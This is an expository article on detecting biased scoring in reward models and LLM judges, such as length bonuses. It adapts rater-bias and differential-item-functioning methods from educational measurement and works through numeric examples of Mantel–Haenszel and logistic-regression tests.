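# Detecting Biased Scoring in Reward Models with Rater Bias Methods from Educational Measurement

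## Reward models as raters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that estimates how good the response is. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores to train their language models and to choose among candidate responses. If some feature of a response raises its score without making it better, training will produce more of that feature. Length is the best-known example, and others include formatting and the mention of particular social groups.

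Examination boards have faced a similar problem for more than a century. A marker may be harsh or may give higher marks for neat handwriting, and an exam question may be harder for one group of pupils than for another equally able group. Educational measurement, the field that studies these faults, has developed statistical tests for them. Applying these tests to a reward model means treating it as another marker, or rater, whose scores need checking.

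### Training and use

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origins of this training method partly to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the three stages it usually has. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. People then compare outputs for the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

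The formula that connects comparisons to scores is much older. Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. With r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two responses have equal scores, the chance that people prefer A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A scores one point higher and 88% when A scores two points higher. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A, measured in logits. Training adjusts the model so that its score gaps fit the choices people made. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point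 lower.

A reward model can learn a bias from annotators' choices even when training works as intended. Suppose annotators who compare two equally good answers of different length pick the longer one 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits their choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 logits, so a reward model that fits the data well will score the longer answer higher by that amount.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 3.2 and 2.2 therefore carry the same information as −4 and −5, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a score's absolute value has no probabilistic meaning on its own. The spread of scores also varies between models, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns against comparing score margins across models.

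Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n responses to a prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the language model to maximize the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If four candidates score 1.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3, best-of-n picks the second. If the fourth also receives the 0.41 length bonus, it wins with 1.71, though the answer is no better.

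*RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative models, which output a scalar, and generative models, which state a preference in natural language. For an audit, generative models belong with LLM judges, which are language models that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses. A judge typically gives a verdict or a score on a fixed scale, whereas a discriminative model outputs a decimal number with no upper or lower limit.

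### An exam question and an essay grader

Picture one question in a mathematics exam, which a pupil gets either right or wrong. The pupil's ability is not directly observable. Psychometricians call such a property a latent trait and write it θ. In the model that Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between this ability and the question's difficulty, b:

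P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

In the Rasch model, a pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a pupil one logit above it has a 73% chance. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve and can be derived from the Rasch model. If two pupils answer the same question and exactly one gets it right, the odds that it was the first pupil are e^(θ₁ − b) / e^(θ₂ − b), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the pupils' abilities and b is the difficulty. The difficulty cancels, leaving e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Hamilton and colleagues credit this derivation to Andrich in 1978. A reward model's score therefore has the same formal role as a Rasch ability, with the response in place of the pupil.

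Essays have no answer key, so the mark depends on the marker as well as on the essay. Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes the main errors markers make. Severity is a tendency to mark consistently too low (leniency is its opposite), and researchers generally consider it the most pervasive and damaging of the effects. A marker with central tendency clusters marks around the middle of the scale. Halo occurs when a general impression influences the marks for distinct criteria, so that an eloquent essay also gets a high mark for factual accuracy. Differential rater functioning occurs when a marker is harsh with some groups of examinees, or on some tasks, and lenient with others.

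Differences in judges' severity can decide who passes an exam. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) analyzed an exam in which 15 judges rated 287 candidates for certification as histotechnologists, the laboratory workers who prepare tissue for the microscope. The exam had 15 tasks worth up to three points each, and three judges shared each candidate's work. The analysis added a term for each judge's severity to Rasch's formula, and the severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. After this adjustment, a candidate with 25 raw points measured 0.43 logits and one with 33 raw points measured 0.41. With a pass mark of 30 raw points, the first would have failed and the second passed, although the eight-point gap reflected which judges they happened to get. The standard error of such a measure was about 0.27 logits, so the adjusted results don't show that the first candidate was better.

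Agreement statistics can miss differences in severity, because two markers may rank essays alike while one marks far lower. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score Brazilian exam essays. The judges' scores all correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their severities differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

The ranking of these faults by seriousness changes for a scalar reward model. Severity alone does little harm, because adding a constant to every score changes neither the response that best-of-n picks nor the optimum in reinforcement learning. The constant matters when a developer applies a fixed cutoff, such as keeping only responses that score above 2, or mixes scores from two models. Compressed scores are a milder problem than in an exam. Halving every gap leaves the best-of-n choice unchanged, though in reinforcement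 learning it has the same effect as doubling β. Halo cannot appear in a model with one output, because it requires several marks per response. A bonus for a cue (a feature, such as length, that may sway the score) is more serious, because it does not cancel when only one of two candidates has the cue.

### Group differences and differential item functioning

Work on biased exam questions grew out of American civil rights law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) recounts how, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers asked whether the tests used for education and hiring discriminated by race. They proposed a series of definitions of a fair test, several of them incompatible, but this effort had mostly faded by the end of the 1970s. Narrower research on bias in individual questions continued. Cleary and Hilton looked for interactions between race and test item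 in 1968, and Scheuneman defined an unbiased item in 1979. The Mantel–Haenszel test, logistic regression and SIBTEST, the procedures still in common use, date from 1988 to 1993.

The modern name for what they detect is differential item functioning, or DIF. An item shows DIF if people who have the same level of the trait but belong to different groups have different chances of giving a particular response. In Rasch's notation, with G equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other:

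log odds of a correct answer = θ − b + δG

An item has this simple kind of DIF when its δ is not zero. A gap in raw results is not enough to show DIF, since one group may know more of the material. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use the established term "impact" for a difference between groups in the trait itself. They add that DIF does not automatically make an item unfair, but is a reason to inspect the item's content and purpose.

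The same distinction applies to long and short answers. A hypothetical set has 100 long answers, 80 good and 20 poor, and 100 short answers, 40 good and 60 poor. Scorer 1 gives every good answer 2 points and every poor one 0. Scorer 2 does the same but adds half a point to each long answer.

| | Good, long | Good, short | Poor, long | Poor, short | Average, long | Average, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
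| Scorer 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Scorer 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Under Scorer 1, long answers average 0.8 points more than short ones only because more of them are good, so none of the gap is bias. Under Scorer 2, the gap is 1.3 points, of which 0.8 is impact and 0.5 is DIF. Comparing averages can also hide bias. If only 40 of the long answers and 65 of the short ones were good, Scorer 2 would give both groups an average of 1.3, and the DIF would not show.

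*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares the average scores that eight reward models gave across demographic groups and finds significant differences in every model. In one model, 25 of 28 group pairs differed. Treating these gaps as bias assumes that the groups' texts deserved equal scores on average. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies learned scorers of machine translation, accounts for quality by defining length bias as the scorer's expected error at a given length, relative to a true quality that comes from human assessment. This definition is very close to DIF, although it comes from a different literature.

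### Carrying the terms over

The correspondence between the two fields looks like this:

| In an exam | In an audit of a scorer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Response | An answer to "How do vaccines work?" |
| Ability, θ | Quality, θ | How accurate and useful the answer is |
| Test item | Prompt or criterion | The question itself, or "states no falsehoods" |
| Rater | Scorer | A reward model or an LLM judge |
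| Examinee group | Cue | With or without bullet points |

Other papers use different mappings, which are easy to confuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) runs a DIF test in which whole AI models are the examinees and the prompts of a safety benchmark are the items. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) distinguish between a language model as an examinee that takes a benchmark, as a judge of other models' outputs, and as a rater of human text. The mapping in the table covers the judge and rater roles.

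The analogy is probably weakest where it treats a response as a pupil. A pupil brings much the same ability to forty questions, and the pattern of right and wrong answers shows how able the pupil is and how hard each question was. A response is a fixed piece of text that answers one prompt and typically gets one score from a given reward model, so it has no stable ability that can be measured across prompts. Scoring it again doesn't help, because the same calculation on the same text gives the same number. If every answer to some prompt scores low, the prompt may be hard, the answers may be bad, or the model may score that topic low, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Linacre and colleagues describe the same problem in human panels, where nobody can separate a hard task from a harsh judge if one judge marks all of one task and another marks all of the next. Their remedy was to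 rotate the judges, but a response can't be rotated through other prompts because it answers only one.

Scoring responses on separate criteria restores some of the lost structure. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has each response judged against a list of criteria, treats each criterion as a test item with its own difficulty, and estimates quality from the pattern of passes and failures. If all criteria discriminate equally, the model reduces to the Rasch model. It assumes that the verdicts are independent given the response's quality, an assumption that a halo effect would violate.

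Differential item functioning (DIF) tests compare pupils of equal ability, usually estimated from their total score on the same exam. A scalar reward model gives each response a single score, with no set of questions to total, so the matching criterion, the measure used to compare responses of equal quality, has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from human ratings.

For the last row of the mapping, an auditor can run a test that an examiner cannot. The auditor can remove the bullet points from an answer and score it again, but an examiner cannot change a pupil's native language and rerun the exam. However, a cue may be part of an answer's quality, since bullet points make some answers easier to follow, whereas group membership is never part of a pupil's ability.

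### Audits so far

Researchers have applied Rasch and DIF methods to machine scorers mainly in studies of LLM judges and essay graders. Besides Sunkavalli's essay study, Sachdeva and Boudol fitted Rasch models to hate-speech ratings from nine language models, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted them to human and LLM ratings of summaries. As of December 2026 there appears to be no published Rasch or DIF audit of a scalar reward model, and researchers have mostly examined these models by other means. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests which of two paired texts a model scores higher, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers to measure and correct their influence.

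Part of the reason may be technical, since Rasch models use marks in ordered categories and reward models do not produce them. Habit may also matter. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that research on reward models and research on automatic evaluation metrics rarely cite each other, even though the two tools do nearly the same job. Such citations made up fewer than 10% of the total. Educational measurement is even further from reward-model research, and in 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine learning.

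The human annotators who label a reward model's training data are also raters, and the same methods could apply to them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests DIF analysis as one way to find out whether annotators who disagree hold different values or interpret the criteria differently. Standard training treats their disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. Checking that assumption requires knowing who gave each label, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cautions that preference datasets do not reliably include rater identities. Outside auditors often have access only to the finished reward model.

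## Choosing what counts as quality and what counts as bias

Before testing a scorer for bias, an auditor has to decide whether the cue has any legitimate bearing on quality and how to determine which responses are equally good (the matching criterion). Either decision can reverse the verdict on the same scorer.

### Whether length is part of quality

An author's surname clearly has no bearing on an essay's quality, but length is harder to classify because longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 judge different versions of its own answers to 805 instructions. Detailed versions beat the ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. But repeating the same answer three times or filling it with broad, unrelated remarks lowered its win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that length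 matters mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. Since GPT-4 was the judge, the experiment shows what GPT-4 rewards, which may not be what readers need. In one example, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred the long answer while people preferred the short one.

Length is treated as a bias largely because it can explain so much of an apparent improvement. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts two results from 2024. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback had brought over fine-tuning alone. Dubois and colleagues adjusted an automatic benchmark for length, which raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The benchmark's judge had apparently given length more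 weight than the voters did. The voters may still have given length some weight, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that controlling for length also substantially reorders model rankings in crowdsourced human preferences.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length for an answer depends on the prompt. For example, they expect "Explain to me like I'm five" to call for a fuller answer than a question about what gives garlic its spice. To test the idea, they trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. They trained one model in the standard way and another on data balanced so that the preferred answer was longer about as often as it was shorter. Another model used ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. They also trained a model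 with their own method, ALBM, which keeps the length score but varies its weight with the prompt.

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Correlation of score with length | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Errors where people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 58% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
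| ALBM | 63% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

The standard model is by far the most biased of the four when bias is measured by correlation with length. But it ranks second in agreement with human choices, ahead of both models whose training suppressed length on every prompt. An auditor who counts any influence of length as bias would reject the standard model, while one who counts only departures from human preference would choose it over ODIN.

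The two error columns are weaker evidence than they look. Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-neutral" if people chose the shorter answer and "length-sensitive" otherwise, regardless of what the prompt required. A scorer that always picked the longer answer would therefore be wrong on every length-neutral pair. Their better evidence comes from another dataset, where people's ratings tracked length more closely in some subject categories than in others.

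They also trained language models against these reward models and had GPT-4o compare the results. The model trained with balanced data wrote answers less than half as long as the standard model's, and it lost to the standard model 45% of the time and won 25%. The ALBM model's answers were about an eighth shorter than the standard model's, and it won 37% of the time and lost 28%. Length bias may explain some of the balanced-data model's losses, since *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that GPT-4 also favors verbosity as a judge.

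Human preference can't settle whether length deserves credit, because the complaint is partly that human raters themselves overvalue it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) partly avoids this problem by counting as length bias only the score differences that length produces among equally correct answers. Its test uses grade-school mathematics problems, with concise correct answers, incorrect answers, and verbose correct answers averaging 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and penalized it.

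*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness by padding answers, which adds words without content, and truncating them, which removes both. Of five LLM judges, at least three preferred padded answers, and those three also picked the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude slightly preferred unpadded answers and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. A plain correlation between score and length would combine a reasonable dislike of truncation with an unreasonable preference for padding.

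For a general-purpose reward model, then, "words that add nothing the reader needs" is probably a better cue to audit than length. Auditing it takes more work because someone has to judge what each prompt needs. The auditor should write the definition down before seeing any scores, since almost anyone could otherwise use the table above to pick a definition that gives the verdict they wanted.

### Choosing a matching criterion

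A scalar reward model has no total test score to match on, so the auditor needs a substitute. *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) lists several for exams, including an earlier test, a different test of the same ability, and an ability estimate from a statistical model. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to a different test of the same ability is another measure of response quality. The realistic candidates are human ratings, checkable correctness, and the average score from other scorers.

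Human ratings cover the widest range of qualities and cost the most. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that human annotation of long reasoning costs more in law and medicine than in mathematics, and that researchers often use language models for labels instead, which adds noise. Human ratings are noisy too. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) measured agreement between pairs of human essay raters with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large disagreements most. Kappa averaged 0.75 on the widely used ASAP dataset and 0.50 on ELLIPSE, a dataset of essays by English learners.

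Human ratings are also not fully independent of a reward model that learned from human choices. If people generally overrate long answers, the reward model and the human ratings used as the criterion will share that bias, and the audit will miss it. The problem is worse if the audit set includes responses from the training data, because the reward model may have learned the individual errors in those ratings. Using new responses and new raters avoids those individual errors, but the audit will still miss biases that people share.

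Correctness is easy to measure when an answer key or a program can check it. The measurement is also highly reliable and does not depend on anyone's taste in prose. But most requests to an assistant have no answer key, and two correct solutions can differ in clarity and completeness. Wallin and Huang warn that a matching variable that omits a relevant part of the intended trait can produce apparent DIF where none exists. For example, if long answers explain their steps better and the auditor matches only on the final number, a scorer that rightly rewards explanation will appear to reward length.

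Averaging other scorers takes very little effort, but the average looks more reliable than it is because most scorers return the same number when run again. According to *Beyond correlation* (2024), human labels tend to vary when people repeat the task, whereas machine errors tend to be systematic, and agreement statistics are not designed to detect systematic errors.

A numerical example that Wallin and Huang give for exam questions also applies to scorers. Suppose five scorers give long answers a bonus of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An auditor who takes the last scorer as the standard will conclude that it is unbiased and that the three fair scorers penalize length by 0.8 logits, and will overestimate the quality of long answers by 0.8 logits. Matching on the average of all five, which has a bonus of 0.28, makes the fair scorers look biased by −0.28. Taking the median bonus, 0, as the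 zero point gives the right answer here, but only because most of the scorers are fair. None of these methods would detect a bonus that all five scorers shared.

When a task has an answer key, correctness is the best starting point, with human ratings added for the qualities it leaves out. Human ratings are hard to avoid for open-ended prompts. Other scorers are useful mainly for identifying which scorer disagrees with the rest. For some cues, auditors can also avoid having to match responses on quality by editing a response so that only the cue changes.

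### How rating error creates false bias

Random error in the ratings creates a false appearance of bias whenever long and short answers differ in true quality, even though the error affects both alike.

Suppose that long answers are better than short ones by Δ on average, and that each human rating x is the true quality θ plus a random error. Within each group, the reliability ρ is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality:

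ρ = variance of θ / (variance of θ + variance of the error)

An answer with an unusually high rating probably had some luck, so its true quality is likely to be closer to its group's average, μ, than its rating is. If quality and error are roughly normally distributed, the expected quality is:

expected θ = μ + ρ(x − μ) = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ

Now take a long and a short answer with the same rating x. The ρx terms cancel, and the expected difference in quality is:

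(1 − ρ)(μ_long − μ_short) = (1 − ρ)Δ

With ρ = 0.7 and Δ = 0.5 standard deviations of true quality, the difference is 0.15. For example, if short answers average 0 and long ones 0.5, a short answer rated 1 has an expected quality of 0.70, and a long answer with the same rating has an expected quality of 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. A scorer that reported true quality exactly would therefore score the long answer 0.15 higher on average, and the audit would record this as length bias.

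The false gap always favors the group that is better on average. If long answers are better, the audit overstates any bonus for length and would miss a real penalty of 0.15.

Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, derived the same result for studies of learning that match pupils on an earlier test. When a pupil from a stronger group and one from a weaker group get the same mark, the stronger pupil is more likely to have had bad luck and will tend to do better next time. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 105 children whose ability never changed. A trait related to ability with a coefficient of 0.4 still appeared to predict improvement in more than 98% of the datasets. Error made up half the variance in test scores, so the formula gives a false effect of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the simulated average was 0.2004.

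A larger audit set makes a false gap more likely to reach statistical significance. With 100 long and 100 short answers, and a scorer whose scores match true quality exactly, the false gap of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.08 and just misses conventional significance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.025 and the gap is six standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found the same pattern in regression studies in psychology, where false positive rates were highest with large samples and moderate reliability, and sometimes approached 100%. *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* (DeMars, 2009) describes the same pattern in two standard DIF procedures, which flag too many fair questions when the groups differ widely, the test is short and the sample is large.

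### Reducing the false gap

The most direct remedy is to collect more ratings of each response. Averaging J independent ratings divides the error variance by J, which raises the reliability from ρ to Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). The table shows the false gap that remains when Δ is 0.5.

| Reliability of one rating | 1 rater | 2 raters | 4 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
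| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The rows for 0.75 and 0.50 roughly match the agreement Uto reports for the two essay datasets. The bottom row matches the average reliability of AI safety ratings in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). At that reliability, even ten raters leave a false gap almost as large as one rater does at 0.70.

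If ten raters are too expensive, a second independent rating still helps, because the correlation between the two ratings within each group estimates ρ. It also allows a check that Eriksson and Häggström take from van Breukelen, who suggested giving pupils two tests before any teaching and looking for an effect where none should exist. An auditor can match responses on the first rating and treat the second as the scorer under test. Any gap between long and short answers then comes from rating error alone. The auditor can rescale the scorer's output so that it rises with the first rating as steeply as the second rating does, then subtract the rating-error gap from the scorer's gap. If the raters themselves favor length, the result is the scorer's length bonus minus theirs.

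An auditor can also correct the ratings before matching by replacing each one with the expected quality from the formula above. In the example, a long answer rated 1 has an expected quality of 0.85, so it should be matched with a short answer rated 1.21. The DIF test SIBTEST includes this kind of correction, and DeMars added it to the Mantel–Haenszel and logistic regression tests. Researchers also correct for rating error when they measure the accuracy of automated essay scoring. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses a statistic that compares machine scores with estimated true scores instead of raw human marks.

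The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the reliability ρ. If the true reliability is 0.5 and the auditor assumes 0.7, 0.14 of the original false gap of 0.25 remains. Computing reliability over long and short answers together overstates it, because the difference between the two groups then counts as true variation.

### Harsh and lenient raters

All these remedies treat rating errors as random. Uto points out that averaging does not remove a bias that raters share. Differences between raters can also distort the results. Suppose one rater scores a point higher than everyone else, and happens to rate 60% of the long answers but only 40% of the short ones. Long answers then gain 0.2 points on average relative to short ones, and a fair scorer will appear biased against them. Assigning raters at random prevents this, but an auditor who uses existing ratings has to correct for it.

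Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tried such a correction in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, using a dataset OpenAI released from its summarization work. It contains 6,312 ratings of summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa was low partly because raters often gave the top score, and on factual accuracy two raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

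They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and each summary's quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

The correction changed the ranking of the summarizers. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. The top-ranked model's raw average had been lowered by severe raters.

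Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the evidence for the new ranking is weaker than the evidence that raters differed. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each summarizer because they could not estimate a joint model from the data. Fixing a scale within each group does not put the groups on a common scale, as Wallin and Huang explain, so some of the change in ranking could come from shifts in the zero point. There is also no independent measure of summary quality to show which ranking is more accurate.

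Someone auditing a reward model needs to know which rater gave each score and needs enough overlap between raters to compare them. Even then, adjusting for severity only shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. If a rater favors long answers, the adjusted scores will still favor them.

Some disagreement between raters may not be error. Niu and colleagues analyzed safety ratings from DICES, a dataset built to capture how different people judge the safety of conversations with an AI system. They used five raters' answers to six questions about harm for each of 100 conversations. Pairs of raters agreed exactly between 28% and 63% of the time, and the raters' severity ranged over 2.49 logits. "Severe" here means giving low scores, and high scores meant harm, so the most severe rater saw the least harm. Yet each rater was consistent by their own standard.

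Niu and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect legitimate views of what is harmful. If so, removing them would discard information, and adding raters would make the average more precise without making it the right standard for everyone. The six questions also did not measure a single trait, so two conversations with the same total could be unsafe in different ways. An auditor who needs a matching criterion for safety would do better to match on each kind of harm separately and to report who the raters were.

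## Testing whether a cue changes the score at equal quality

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) compares responses of equal quality that differ in the cue and measures how much their outcomes differ. The standard tests come from exams, where each answer is right or wrong, so they apply most directly when scores are yes or no. A reward model's scores become yes-or-no decisions when a developer keeps the responses that score above a cutoff and discards the rest.

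### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel published their test in 1959 for medical studies that compare sick people with healthy ones. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) proposed using it for exam questions. Holland and Thayer wrote the paper for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE. Researchers usually cite the version published two years later.

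The auditor first sorts the responses into strata of similar quality. Within each stratum, a two-by-two table counts how many responses with and without the cue the scorer accepted and rejected. The test then combines these tables into a single odds ratio. Suppose an auditor has 300 long and 300 short responses, with human ratings that divide them into three strata:

| Quality | Long, accepted | Long, rejected | Short, accepted | Short, rejected | Odds ratio |
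|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 1.71 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 1.83 |
| High | 85 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 1.89 |

In the low stratum, the odds of acceptance are 30/70 for long responses and 20/80 for short ones, which gives a ratio of 1.71. To combine the strata, let A and B be the numbers of accepted and rejected long responses in a stratum, C and D the same for short responses, and N the stratum's total:

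α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = (12 + 16.5 + 10.625) / (7 + 9 + 5.625) = 1.81

At equal quality, the odds of acceptance are therefore 1.81 times as high for a long response as for a short one.

To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor works out how many long responses the scorer would accept if length made no difference. Half the responses in each stratum are long, so half the acceptances should be too: 25, 52.5 and 80, or 157.5 in all. The actual number is 175. The variance of this count in each stratum is the product of the table's two row totals and two column totals, divided by N²(N − 1), and the three variances add up to 29.99. The test statistic is:

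χ² = (|175 − 157.5| − 0.5)² / 29.99 = 9.6

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

ETS converts the odds ratio to the scale on which it reports question difficulty, called delta:

Δ = −2.35 ln α = −2.35 × 0.593 = −1.39

Here the long responses are the reference group, which the auditor suspects the scorer of favoring, and the short responses are the focal group. A negative Δ means the scorer favors the reference group. The sign is easy to get backwards. A course tutorial that Briggs (2026) wrote with the AI tool Claude Code first describes odds ratios above 1 as favoring the focal group, but its worked results treat them as favoring the reference group. An auditor can check the direction by adding a known bonus to the long responses' scores and rerunning the test.

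An odds ratio is also hard to picture. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) explains that ETS used the Mantel–Haenszel test to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Standardization averages the within-stratum differences in acceptance rate, weighting each stratum by its share of the focal group. In the example, the differences are 10, 15 and 10 percentage points, so at equal quality the scorer accepts long responses 11.7 points more often on average.

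The strata have to be narrow. With only one stratum, the test would compare overall acceptance rates, and any real difference in quality between long and short responses would count as bias. Wide strata have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### How large an effect matters

ETS sorts exam questions into three categories by the size of Δ, ignoring its sign:

| Category | Size of Δ | Odds ratio | ETS's policy |
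|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 | Below 1.53 | Acceptable |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | Use with caution |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | Use only if content experts can justify it |

Category B also requires that Δ differ significantly from zero, and category C requires that its size be significantly greater than 1. The length effect in the example therefore falls in category B. But with only 600 responses, the standard error of Δ is about 0.44 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.25 to −0.54, which is too wide to rule out category A or C.

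Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. One reason is that if the true size of Δ is exactly at the cutoff of 1.5, about half of all estimates will fall below it no matter how much data the auditor collects. It is better to report the estimate and its interval than the letter alone.

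Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even trivial differences can become statistically significant. Briggs's tutorial uses data from 1,500 students to test 31 mathematics questions for DIF between girls and boys. Eight questions show statistically significant DIF, but five of those are in category A (negligible DIF). Audit sets can be far larger, because scoring another response takes very little compute. With 100,000 long and 100,000 short responses of equal quality, acceptance rates of 51% and 50% would differ by more than four standard errors, though Δ would be only −0.09. Health researchers handle this by requiring a minimum effect size. *Psychometric validation of a brief self-report measure of misophonia symptoms*, for example, disregards DIF smaller than 0.2 standard deviations to avoid flagging trivial differences.

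ETS's cutoffs may be too lenient for reward models, because a biased exam question is one among dozens, while a length bonus affects every response the model scores. The length bonus of 0.41 logits in the earlier annotator example equals 0.95 on the delta scale, which ETS would call negligible. But it is enough to change which of several close candidates wins a best-of-n selection.

### Effects that change with quality

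In the example, the odds ratio is nearly the same in all three strata. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. DIF is non-uniform when the effect of the cue depends on quality, and the Mantel–Haenszel test can miss it entirely. Suppose another scorer produces these counts:

| Quality | Long, accepted | Long, rejected | Short, accepted | Short, rejected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 1.71 |
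| Middle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| High | 70 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 0.58 |

Length helps poor responses and hurts good ones. The two effects cancel, and the combined odds ratio is exactly 1.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern. With q for quality and L equal to 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, the full model is:

log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁q + β₂L + β₃qL

The auditor fits the model three times, first with quality alone, then with the cue added, and then with the product of quality and the cue added as well. If adding the cue significantly improves the fit, there is uniform DIF. If adding the product significantly improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. Each of these comparisons uses a χ² statistic with one degree of freedom. Comparing the first model with the third tests for both kinds of DIF at once, using two degrees of freedom.

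With the three quality levels coded −1, 0 and 1, the model fits the second table exactly, with β₁ = 1.39, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −0.54. One step up in quality raises the log odds of acceptance by 1.39 for short responses but only 0.85 for long ones, so the scorer separates good responses from bad less well when they are long. The χ² statistic for the product term is 5.4, which is significant even with only 600 responses.

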